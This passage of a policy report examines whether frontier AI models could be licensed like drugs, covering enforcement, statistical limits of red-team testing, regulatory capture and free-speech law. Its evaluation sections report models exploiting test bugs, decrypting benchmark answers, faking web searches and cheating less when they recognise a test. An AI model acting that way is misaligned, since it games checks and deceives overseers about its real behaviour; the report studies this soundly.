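Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that common international rules matter far more for AI than for medicines. They offer one encouraging precedent from Europe, where countries once approved drugs on weaker evidence than the United States did but later moved towards the stricter American approach instead of competing to be lax. The precedent is limited because a model released under one country's weak rules is available everywhere the same day, whereas Europe's lax approvals did not put unapproved pills in American pharmacies.

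### What can people do with three months?

A short delay can still be useful if defenders use it to fix flaws. Suppose Heron is very good at finding flaws in hospital software, and hospitals need 60 days to install a fix. If Larkfield sells Heron to everyone at once, attackers and defenders start on the same day. If a regulator first limits Heron to the software's makers, they can find the flaws and most hospitals can install the fixes before an open-weight model catches up 93 days later.

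A three-month delay would help much less against a new pathogen. Disease surveillance and stockpiles take years to build, according to Anthropic's framework, so the delay would be useful only if these preparations were already well advanced. The case for a temporary delay therefore depends on the particular danger, and a regulator that delayed every model for the same period would often waste time.

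### The weapons analogy under the same conditions

Plutonium meets Carpenter and Ezell's conditions even better than medicines do. It stays the same substance, few organisations hold it, and inspectors can weigh it. The closest equivalent in AI is the chips. Barnett writes that a small number of factories make virtually all the advanced ones, with equipment from a handful of suppliers. Officials could plausibly count new chips as they leave the factory and track where large numbers of them end up.

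A trained model is much harder to guard. It may take 10,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A thief who copies the parameters leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Even a government that had deleted every copy of a dangerous model could not prove it to a rival. Pathogens are a closer comparison, although growing stolen bacteria takes a laboratory and some skill.

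Nuclear controls also remain effective for longer. The amount of plutonium a bomb needs depends on physics and does not fall sixfold a year, so a country that lacked the material in 1980 could not expect to build a bomb with a tiny fraction of that amount by 1982.

Most uses of Heron are also harmless, which is not true of a missile. AI Frontiers argues that governments may reasonably restrict technology designed for unlawful misuse or with no other plausible use, but not a general-purpose technology on weak evidence of danger. This goes a little too far, because governments already control machine tools and reactor fuel, nearly all of which people use for peaceful purposes, and let approved laboratories study anthrax because the research is valuable. A technology with harmless uses can still be licensed, but the public loses more when access to it is restricted. Limiting Heron to a few approved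 organisations would deprive millions of people of something useful, whereas the public loses very little when only a few laboratories can handle anthrax, so the danger from Heron would have to be much greater to justify the restriction.

Barnett largely agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how hard enforcement would be, but draws the opposite conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor see the surveillance it would need as a reason to give up on licensing. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that worries about human extinction from AI, sees it as a reason to start early, before chips spread and training gets cheaper. Under Barnett's plan, governments would move large groups of chips into monitored data centres, ban training above a threshold, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. They might also interview researchers regularly about their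 work. A person's view of this will depend mostly on how likely they think a catastrophe is.

Checking Heron before sale would take much less than this. Barnett accepts that governments willing to settle for less assurance may not need to monitor every training run. Regulators could enforce a licence for the few companies at the frontier through their records, inspections of their offices and the threat of losing the American market. The licence would not stop a determined foreign government or someone who had already stolen the parameters.

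## Can today's tests show that a model is safe enough to release?

A regulator that can hold Heron back still has to determine whether Heron is safe enough to release. Current tests are good at finding common failures and can sometimes show that a model is dangerous. They cannot yet show that a rare, catastrophic failure won't happen, which most of the certification proposals would require.

A trial of a blood-pressure pill measures a defined outcome in patients much like those who will later take the drug, and compares them with a group that does not take it. A certifier judging Heron would have to know the most it can do, what it tends to do, whether its safeguards hold against people who try to get around them, and how much harm would follow if they didn't. Nobody can recruit a representative sample of Heron's future users, because they include attackers who have not thought of their attacks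 yet.

### Capability tests

A capability test counts how many of a set of tasks a model solves. The score gives a lower limit on the model's abilities, but a certifier needs an upper limit. In June 2026, METR, an independent group that tests frontier models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model METR had tried had solved, and METR could not use the tasks to put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged, partly from information Anthropic supplied, that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

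Tests of dangerous biology have to use harmless substitutes. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several such tests that OpenAI reported in November. In one, the model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments, and in another it carries out simulated laboratory work on benign organisms. A high score on such tests would be a reason to worry, but a low score on 21 experiments would be weak evidence that the model is safe.

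A model's score can also depend on what testers count as cheating. METR's June 2026 review of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found that the model often exploited bugs in the test environment or broke the rules of a task, and that its measured ability depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. Two competent evaluators could therefore report quite different abilities from the same runs. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Cheating makes the score unreliable, but a certifier would also want to know that the model is capable of it.

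### How much does a model help a novice?

The nearest thing in AI to a drug trial is a study that compares people who have a model's help with people who don't. Two such studies from February 2026 had different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions on a computer. Those with only the internet were right about 5% of the time, compared with more than 17% for those who also had AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory. Access to AI did not help novices complete the main sequence of tasks, though it helped with one of them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

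The laboratory trial is closer to what a certifier cares about, because growing something requires skills that people find hard to learn from text. But so few people in either group completed the main sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It also used models from mid-2025, which are now much less capable than the best models.

Larkfield's imaginary trial with 200 novices has the same weakness. Heron passed the second time because the gap between the groups had fallen to one percentage point. If four in 100 people produced a workable plan with Heron and three in 100 did so without it, the 95% confidence interval would run from a success rate about four points lower with Heron to one about six points higher, so Heron might be no safer than when it failed. Even with the same one-point result, Larkfield would have needed about 650 people in each group to show that the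 gap was below the agreed three points.

Anthropic uses judges to assess how much a model helps experts, who can already do much of the work without it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an exercise in which graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the participants' reports without Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model fell short of the company's next danger threshold, but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what score would have crossed it. In a drug trial, the drug company and the regulator agree on the required result beforehand.

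### Rare failures

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave. Suppose they send Heron n independent requests and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that clean result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible, which is roughly

p = 3/n.

So after 3,000 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The table shows how many trials stricter limits require, and how many failures a day each limit would still allow if Heron handled 100 million such requests daily.

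| Limit on the failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures | Failures permitted each day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 100 |

A single failure raises the requirement in the last row to about 4.7 million trials.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares eight widely used sets of test questions with these requirements. Seven were large enough to rule out a failure rate of one in 100, so they are useful for detecting common harms. The largest had 2,100 questions, which is too few to rule out even a rate of one in 1,000. If a model fails once in 1,000 requests, testing it with a popular set of 520 questions has a 59% chance of producing no failures.

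When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it announced that the model had gone beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases on a new test, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). That is a big improvement, but readers also need to know the number of runs. After zero failures in 100 runs, a true failure rate as high as 3% would still be plausible, while after zero in 10,000 the limit would be about 0.03%. Kaur looked at nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave the exact number of both failures and trials. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

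This calculation assumes that the requests are independent, but test writers usually produce many variations on a few ideas. If they write 25 versions of each request and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction divides the number of requests by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. Three million requests would then provide only as much information as about 880,000 independent ones.

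Attackers cause a worse problem because they don't choose requests at random. If one phrasing in 10,000 defeats Heron's safeguards, someone whose software tries 10,000 phrasings has a 63% chance of finding one that works. They can then post it online, and the safeguards may fail almost every time someone copies it. Drug trials also miss rare side effects, but patients don't try to find those effects or spread them to other people.

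A certifier can learn more from fewer trials by using skilled attackers. Suppose a red team can break into 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against Heron, the odds that Heron is unsafe fall ninefold, since (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1) = 1/9. Kaur calculates that a fixed list would need about 4,400 clean answers to shift the odds by the same factor when the choice is between a failure rate of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000. But if the team can also break into 85% of acceptable models, its failure reduces the odds by only a third. A certifier must therefore try the team on both unsafe and acceptable models to know how much its failure reduces the odds. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build models with a known dangerous ability but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. The success rate against acceptable models is even harder to estimate.

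### Do test results predict behaviour in use?

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI directly tested whether a model's behavior before release predicts its behavior afterward. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had the new model write a replacement. An automated grader counted the bad replies. After the release, the researchers ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

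When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts, covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On those categories, the new method was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%, little better than chance. The usual test was therefore a poor predictor of behaviour in ordinary use, though its designers chose hard prompts to put the model under stress.

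The new method has limits too. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as before. It also predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues blame most of their large errors on differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers can probably fix. The study also left out business customers and programmers who connect to the models directly.

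More data would help less with catastrophes. If a model fails once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of including a failure. New abilities could also create dangers that would not appear in older conversations.

An outside certifier might get weaker forecasts than these. When the researchers replaced OpenAI's private conversations with a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their predictions of which of two models would behave better were right 64% of the time. If lawmakers wanted good forecasts, they would probably have to give the certifier access to private records.

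### Models that notice the test

A pill has the same effect in a trial as at home, but a model may behave better if it notices that someone is testing it, and traditional tests are easy to notice. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort its own transcripts into tests and real conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations. In tests of whether it would act against its instructions or cheat, the model also reasoned explicitly, without being asked, about being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the test. It did so in only 0.018% of real conversations. Rates in the simulated deployments were much closer to those in real use.

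Models' awareness of being tested was already a concern in October 2025, when *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized that it was being tested. Such awareness has since become more common. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of it in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length, according to the news site Forkast. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more such signs in the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the card's main findings.

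Anthropic also looks for awareness that a model does not put into words. An investigator uses tools that interpret the model's internal activity, and a second model judges whether the first treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The second model found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The companies define and measure awareness differently, so their percentages are not comparable.

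*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides some early evidence on the size of the effect. It tested Claude Fable 5.2, the more heavily guarded version of the same model, on a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by mentioning that the task was part of a benchmark of behaviour. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and its author calls it very tentative. If a similar gap turned up more widely, a certifier could measure a failure rate about a fifth of the rate users would meet, and running more of the same tests would not correct the error.

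### Arguing from several kinds of evidence

No single test can show that a model is safe enough to release, so a certifier might ask Larkfield for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use. Larkfield would break its main claim into smaller ones and attach evidence to each. Nuclear engineers use much the same method to argue that reactors are safe.

A safety case can support a stricter limit than direct testing can. Suppose Heron fails to refuse one in 1,000 dangerous requests, and a separate filter misses one in 1,000 dangerous answers. If the two fail independently, a dangerous answer gets through once in a million dangerous requests, and Larkfield can test each safeguard with thousands of trials instead of millions. But attackers will look for requests that defeat both safeguards, and if one request in 20,000 does, the true rate is at least 50 times the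 calculated rate.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a real example of such an argument. Its section on models that might act against people's wishes makes eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice. Four smaller claims support that one, including one about past models and one about test results. The company also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may notice tests more often than it believes. That error could weaken several of the claims at once, much as a single request defeats both of Heron's safeguards.

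Writing the argument down at least lets outsiders criticize it and the company revise it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk due to misalignment from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about how models had behaved during hacking tests. A regulator would still have to decide whether a "low" risk was acceptable for release.

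### Who would check the evidence?

Outside evaluators currently have little time and work on terms that the developers agree to. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access under an unpaid agreement. It relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could suggest edits to the summary before METR approved the final text. The company reports that METR's findings were consistent with its own, but this agreement is weaker evidence because both started from the same information. OpenAI's lawyers and press staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR discloses all these terms. Its November 2026 review of Claude Mythos 5.2 refers readers to a later assessment, for which METR had seen much more of Anthropic's internal information.

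Some of the bills would give CAISI legal powers, but its budget is about $15 million a year. If it spent all of that on reviewing 20 models, it would have $750,000 for each. Skipping one large drug trial saves at least $30 million, by the FDA leaders' figures. The comparison is a little unfair because drug companies pay for their own trials, and AI developers could do the same. CAISI would still need people who could judge the trials and repeat the most important parts. The $100 million a year that Sexton asks for looks modest for that job.

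### Deciding without proof

A regulator can act sensibly without certainty by refusing a model that fails a test and demanding a safety margin when the results are unclear. Anthropic did something like this voluntarily in September 2026. It judged that its new model fell short of the more serious of two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, but was not sure, so it kept the biological safeguards from the previous release. It also set its hacking filters strictly enough to block some harmless requests, and offered the less restricted version only to vetted users. Such margins inconvenience honest researchers, and a regulator would have to decide how much inconvenience to accept.

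The regulator could also release a model in stages. OpenAI began GPT-5.6 with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, according to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), and Sexton would give first access to people who defend critical infrastructure. If 10,000 vetted users each had 100 conversations with Heron and nothing went wrong, Larkfield would have a million real conversations as evidence, far more than in any of the public test sets. Vetted users seldom try to build weapons, though, so a staged release would reveal much more about accidents than about misuse.

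Finally, a regulator could insist on better tests. Kaur recommends that developers name in advance the harms they will test for, the failure rates they hope to detect and the results that would stop a release. Kaur also recommends that independent bodies keep some test questions secret. Few developers will do all this voluntarily if their rivals don't, but a regulator could reject any application that left it out. Drug trials improved similarly after Congress gave the FDA the power to demand them. *Certified Safe* nevertheless lists better evaluation among its most urgent recommendations and says it should begin before any approval system does. Ziosi and colleagues write that lawmakers may entrench ineffective rules if they act too soon and leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait.

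The history of drug trials is a good argument for letting a regulator demand evidence about AI, but a weaker one for treating a pass as proof of safety. Researchers could improve trial methods over decades because a drug cannot recognise that it is in a trial. An AI model may learn to recognise a test, so a test that works on Heron may stop working on the next model.

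## Would licensing protect large companies and give officials power over speech?

Many critics of licensing object to officials having any power to refuse a release, so better tests would not answer their objection. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, said that the Trump administration might hold back advanced models until they were "proven safe", as the FDA does with drugs. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a follow-up to Thierer and Chilson's attack on licensing, replied that requiring approval would favour the largest developers and probably violate the right to free speech.

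### Who can afford a review?

Suppose a licence review costs every applicant $50 million and takes four months. The fee would be 1% of annual revenue for Larkfield, which has sales of $5 billion, and half for a start-up with sales of $100 million. The start-up may also have only a year's cash and no older model to sell while it waits. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the conservative think tank AEI, likewise argues that the cost of complying before release favours established developers.

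Privacy law provides an example that researchers have measured. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, tracked the technology suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used around the time the European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation in 2018. A week after enforcement began, the sites' use of suppliers had fallen by 15% for EU residents. The sites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share.

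The overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, but Johnson and colleagues found that the effect persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators scrutinised most. Licensing frontier models would put the whole market under close scrutiny, so the lasting effect may be the better guide. But the comparison is loose, because the privacy law required no licence and websites, not regulators, dropped the smaller suppliers. The generic drug market offers similar tentative evidence, since more manufacturers entered it when regulatory barriers fell after 2017.

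Supporters reply that a licence need not cover small companies. Under the size test in Anthropic's framework, the start-up would be exempt at first. Once it reached the $500 million revenue limit, the review would cost it 10% of its revenue, still ten times Larkfield's share. The exemption would therefore protect new companies but leave the heaviest burden on medium-sized ones, which are probably the most likely to take customers from the leaders. A regulator could set its fees in proportion to revenue, but medium-sized companies would still have to pay for their own trials and wait for the result.

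Supporters also point out that few companies can afford to develop frontier models even without licensing. If a model costs a billion dollars to train, a $50 million review adds 5% to the cost, which would deter few companies that could afford the training.

*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* also warns that many products would run on the same few models and share their flaws. Suppose ten employers each use software that wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If the ten programs make independent mistakes, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is one in 10 billion. If all ten employers use the same model and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is one in ten. Attackers who find a security flaw in a shared model could exploit it in thousands of products.

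Licensing could make this worse by reducing the number of models, but the problem can arise without it. Narayanan and Kapoor's example was GPT-3.5, which thousands of applications already used in 2023. A review might also find a common flaw before it spread.

Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Politico that many of the most worrying risks come from developers' internal use of their models. Barriers to release would not reduce those risks, and they would lengthen the time a company has an advanced model that outside experts cannot examine. A review before internal use, as in the SAFE AI Act, would address the risks of internal use but not the longer wait for outside experts to examine the model.

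### Who would write the rules?

Large developers might also shape the rules to suit themselves. The economist George Stigler argued that small, organised groups lobby for laws that benefit them, while the cost is spread too thinly for most people to oppose them. The R Street Institute applies a related theory, "bootleggers and Baptists", to AI. The name comes from laws against Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers welcomed because the laws closed their legal competitors. In the AI version, people who sincerely fear the technology make the public case for a licence that big developers want for commercial reasons.

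Narayanan and Kapoor saw the lobbying for licences in 2023 as regulatory capture already under way. But a company's motives do not show that a rule is bad. Anthropic's size test would also exempt start-ups, which a company trying to keep competitors out would want to burden. Anthropic might still prefer its own bill to a stricter one.

Other industries could try to influence the regulator too. Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance warns in *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that a timid agency might refuse to approve a model that gives professional advice for fear of upsetting occupational licensing boards.

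Capture can also make a regulator too lenient. Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, and an agency as small as CAISI would have to rely heavily on what those companies told it. Leniency would not keep rivals out, but it would make Heron's certificate mean little. Congress could reduce the problem by giving the agency secure funding and its own testing staff, and by letting the agency rather than the developer choose any private auditors.

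Lobbyists can also influence lighter rules, such as the wording of a disclosure form or a technical standard. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines the feasibility of disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. The shorter version, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, warns that hurried proposals may "distract, fail, or backfire". The risk of capture is therefore a reason to design any of these rules carefully, and only a partial reason to prefer the others to licensing.

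### Could officials use a veto to punish or pressure a company?

A licence gives officials something valuable to withhold. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, notes that a government that vets models could demand concessions from developers, because they would need its approval to earn revenue from their models. These concessions might serve the public at first and later restrict what models may say. The institute adds that China's government already decides which AI products its citizens can use and what those products can say.

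Suppose an official tells Larkfield privately that its model Heron is unfair to the president and that the licence review may take a while. Larkfield retrains Heron, and the licence arrives on time. Since nobody refused the licence, a court has no decision to review.

A federal court found that officials punished an AI company for its views. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* explains that Anthropic had publicly opposed the Pentagon's use of its model for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that on 27 August 2026, a judge permanently barred the administration from enforcing a set of rules meant to cut Anthropic off from the federal government. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk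 designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation unlawful retaliation.

If these officials had had a licensing law, they could have threatened all of Anthropic's sales of a new model, not just its government business. Retaliation would also have been harder to prove, because an official can nearly always point to an ambiguous test result. The courts did act as a check, but the final ruling came five months after a preliminary one in the company's favour, which is longer than the time separating the best frontier model from the tenth best.

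Supporters of licensing answer that a statute can limit this power, and one opponent partly agrees. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, expects a licensing agency to punish companies that politicians dislike and considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed. But Londoño thinks the informal controls the White House used in June 2026 may be worse, because they came without a public standard, published reasons or an appeal. A process set by Congress would provide these, and Londoño asks for one limited to significant risks.

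Such rules would help Larkfield. If Heron could go on sale once a 60-day deadline passed, the official could not threaten an endless review. Published reasons would make a weak excuse easier to spot, and a public log of contacts with applicants would discourage private hints. But formal procedures alone are not enough. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) gives the example of former national security officials, who must submit their books for review before publication, a process that has led to years of disputes over delays and restrictions on legitimate speech.

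Softer rules can have a similar effect. The Cato Institute examined a bill that combines voluntary standards, disclosure and private audits, and warned that developers might narrow the range of their models' output to look safe. It suggests that the requirements should not depend on the opinions in a model's output and should suppress content only to prevent a short list of catastrophic harms. These limits would also make the rules easier to defend in court.

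### When does a licence become censorship?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, or forbidding speech before it happens. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not shown that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 a lower court stopped a magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper published related material.

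Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider how these cases would apply to AI. They expect a ban on publishing AI research to face the strict 1971 test, and a licence to release a model to face a milder one, like the test for the permits that American cities and states have required for parades and films. These fairly optimistic conclusions may partly reflect their hopes, since they favour approval regulation and Scher works at the same institute as Barnett.

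Under that test, a licensing law needs clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and the government must justify refusing a license. A law that regulates only the time, place and manner of speech, regardless of its content, does not need these safeguards.

The government's duty to justify a refusal conflicts with a main purpose of approval regulation, which is to keep a model off the market while evidence is missing. Officials who know nothing about Heron could not easily prove it dangerous. The rules could address this by specifying the required trial and the passing result. The government would then have to prove only that Larkfield had not run the trial with 200 novices, or that Heron had exceeded the three-point limit.

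### Are Heron's parameters speech?

These limits apply only if a rule about releasing Heron restricts speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with one another, and text that people produce with Heron, which is their own speech. They think it probably doesn't protect Heron's parameters, because the parameters are instructions to a machine and nobody reads them.

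Mark and Scher compare parameters to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, rather than the source code that programmers read. They say that in *Bernstein*, a 1999 case about encryption software, the Ninth Circuit appeals court rejected the idea that object code is speech. The Third Circuit described the case differently in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). It said the Ninth Circuit had protected the source code but expressed no opinion on object code, because it had no evidence about how people used object code to communicate. The Ninth Circuit later withdrew the whole decision. In *Corley* (2001), another appeals court presumed that both kinds of code were protected when programmers used them to communicate with each other. The precedent for leaving parameters unprotected is therefore weaker than Mark and Scher suggest.

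The Third Circuit case concerned computer files for making guns with a 3D printer. New Jersey had made it a crime to distribute them to people in the state who were not registered or licensed gun manufacturers. The court held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code. Judges must look at the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, the code's purpose, and what it expresses, if anything. The company lost because it had not said enough about what its files expressed.

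Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argues that the ruling still improved technology companies' chances of protection, depending on how expressive judges find their code. The ruling does not bind courts in California, where several large AI developers are based. The gun company has asked the Supreme Court to hear its appeal, and the docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November. The court has not yet decided whether to take the case.

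It is hard to predict how a judge would apply these factors to Heron. Its parameters are unreadable numbers that make a computer do something, which suggests they are functional. But they make the computer write text, which a gun file doesn't do.

A developer could also argue that the model expresses the company's own values. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, bases this argument on *303 Creative*, a Supreme Court case about a designer of wedding websites. The state called the websites a commercial product, but the court treated them as speech because they would contain original words and images that conveyed a message. Anthropic writes a constitution of values for Claude and trains the model on it, so Claude may similarly express Anthropic's message. This argument would be strong against a licence condition about Heron's politics but weaker against a test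 of whether Heron can break into a power station.

Even if Heron is speech, the government can regulate it for a good enough reason. In *Corley*, the court upheld a ban on distributing software that unlocked DVDs because the law was aimed at what the code did. Such content-neutral rules must serve an important public interest. A rule against answers about making pathogens depends on content, so it would have to be narrow and serve a compelling interest.

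Mark and Scher think that a rule on biological weapons could meet the stricter requirement. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid legal training for designated terrorist groups without proof that the groups were planning an imminent attack. They are less sure that judges would accept more abstract fears about losing control of AI.

### Which licensing laws would probably survive?

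A president probably couldn't create a licensing system without Congress. The major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied to a climate rule in 2022, requires an agency to have clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Since 2024, judges have also stopped deferring to an agency's own reading of its powers. Mark and Scher find no existing agency with clear enough authority. NIST can write standards but cannot enforce them, and the Defense Production Act is meant to secure supplies for national defence.

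The table gives the likely prospects of several designs, based mostly on their analysis.

| Design | Main legal weakness | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing AI research | Strict test for prior restraint | Poor without hard evidence of severe harm |
| Licence created by executive order | No clear authority from Congress | Poor |
| Licence by statute, with a vague safety standard and no deadline | Too much discretion over possible speech | Poor if courts treat models as speech |
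| Licence by statute, with tests for listed dangers, a deadline and appeal | May restrict content | Fairly good |
| Mandatory disclosure | Forces companies to speak | Unsettled |

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) point out in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that even disclosure rules may lead to lawsuits. Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The trial court refused to suspend the law, and xAI appealed, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. Switching from licensing to transparency would therefore reduce the legal risk without removing it.

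Even under a valid law, an agency could act too slowly. To change its tests, it must normally send the draft to the White House for up to 90 days, take public comments for 30 to 60 days, and send the final version back for up to another 90. These steps can take 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule or answer the comments. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, it would fall by more than two-thirds in that time. Mark and Scher count 208 days as the time that approval can take for a new form asking companies for information, but the steps they list add up to 268 when the White House's final review is included.

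Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the AI agency from much of this process. The exemption would let the agency act faster but remove some of the public scrutiny that protects against capture and political abuse. Congress could compromise by letting urgent changes to tests take effect immediately and expire after six months unless the agency had completed the full process. Changes to who needs a licence, or to the grounds for refusing one, could still require public comment first.

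### Would licensing help China?

One argument against licensing is that American companies would lose their lead over China while they waited for permission. Supporters of a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws made a similar argument in 2025, though Congress did not pass the freeze. The Center for Data Innovation notes that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. No current AI proposal would require a review nearly that long, but Moonshot's model is only about three months behind on Raschka's measure, so even a short review could erase the American lead in products on sale.

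A delay in selling Heron would delay Larkfield's research less than it delayed the sale. Larkfield's engineers could keep using Heron to build the next model, and the government could use it for defence if the licence covered only public release. But Larkfield would lose income it could have spent on research, and foreign customers might choose a Chinese model and stay with it. Requiring a licence to train models would damage the American lead more, because it could slow development itself.

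Mark and Scher argue that approval would strengthen the United States by keeping valuable technology away from rivals. This is plausible if a licence requires good security or stops Larkfield from publishing Heron's parameters, which Chinese developers could otherwise download. It is less convincing if the review only checks how Heron answers questions. Chinese developers are also only a few months behind even though their government can veto AI products, which makes it harder to argue that any approval system must leave a country unable to compete.

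How much weight to give the rivalry depends partly on which danger seems worse. Suppose an American model and a Chinese model each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and an American licence halves the risk from the first. The combined risk would fall only from about 2% to 1.5%. Someone who mainly fears accidents might still think this worth a few months' delay, but someone who mainly fears Chinese military superiority probably wouldn't. If both countries agreed to test their models, the risk would fall further and the delay would be less of a disadvantage to either side, but each would need a way to check that the other was complying.

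## What happened when the US government blocked an AI model in June 2026?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department required an export licence before foreigners could use two models that Anthropic had just released, and the company shut both down worldwide for nearly three weeks. Congress had passed no law for licensing AI models, so officials used a law written for other purposes. The episode is still the closest the United States has come to testing a government veto over a frontier model.

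### From "an FDA drug" to a voluntary order

The debate began in April, when Anthropic announced that a model called Mythos was unusually good at hacking. By early May, officials were considering a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test the models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

On 6 May, Kevin Hassett told Fox Business that the White House was studying an order under which future models that create security risks would be "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Taken literally, this would have been approval regulation.

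President Trump rejected a draft order hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly because David Sacks had raised concerns, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Tech Policy Press notes that the draft ruled out mandatory licensing, so Hassett's idea had apparently been dropped before Trump rejected the order.

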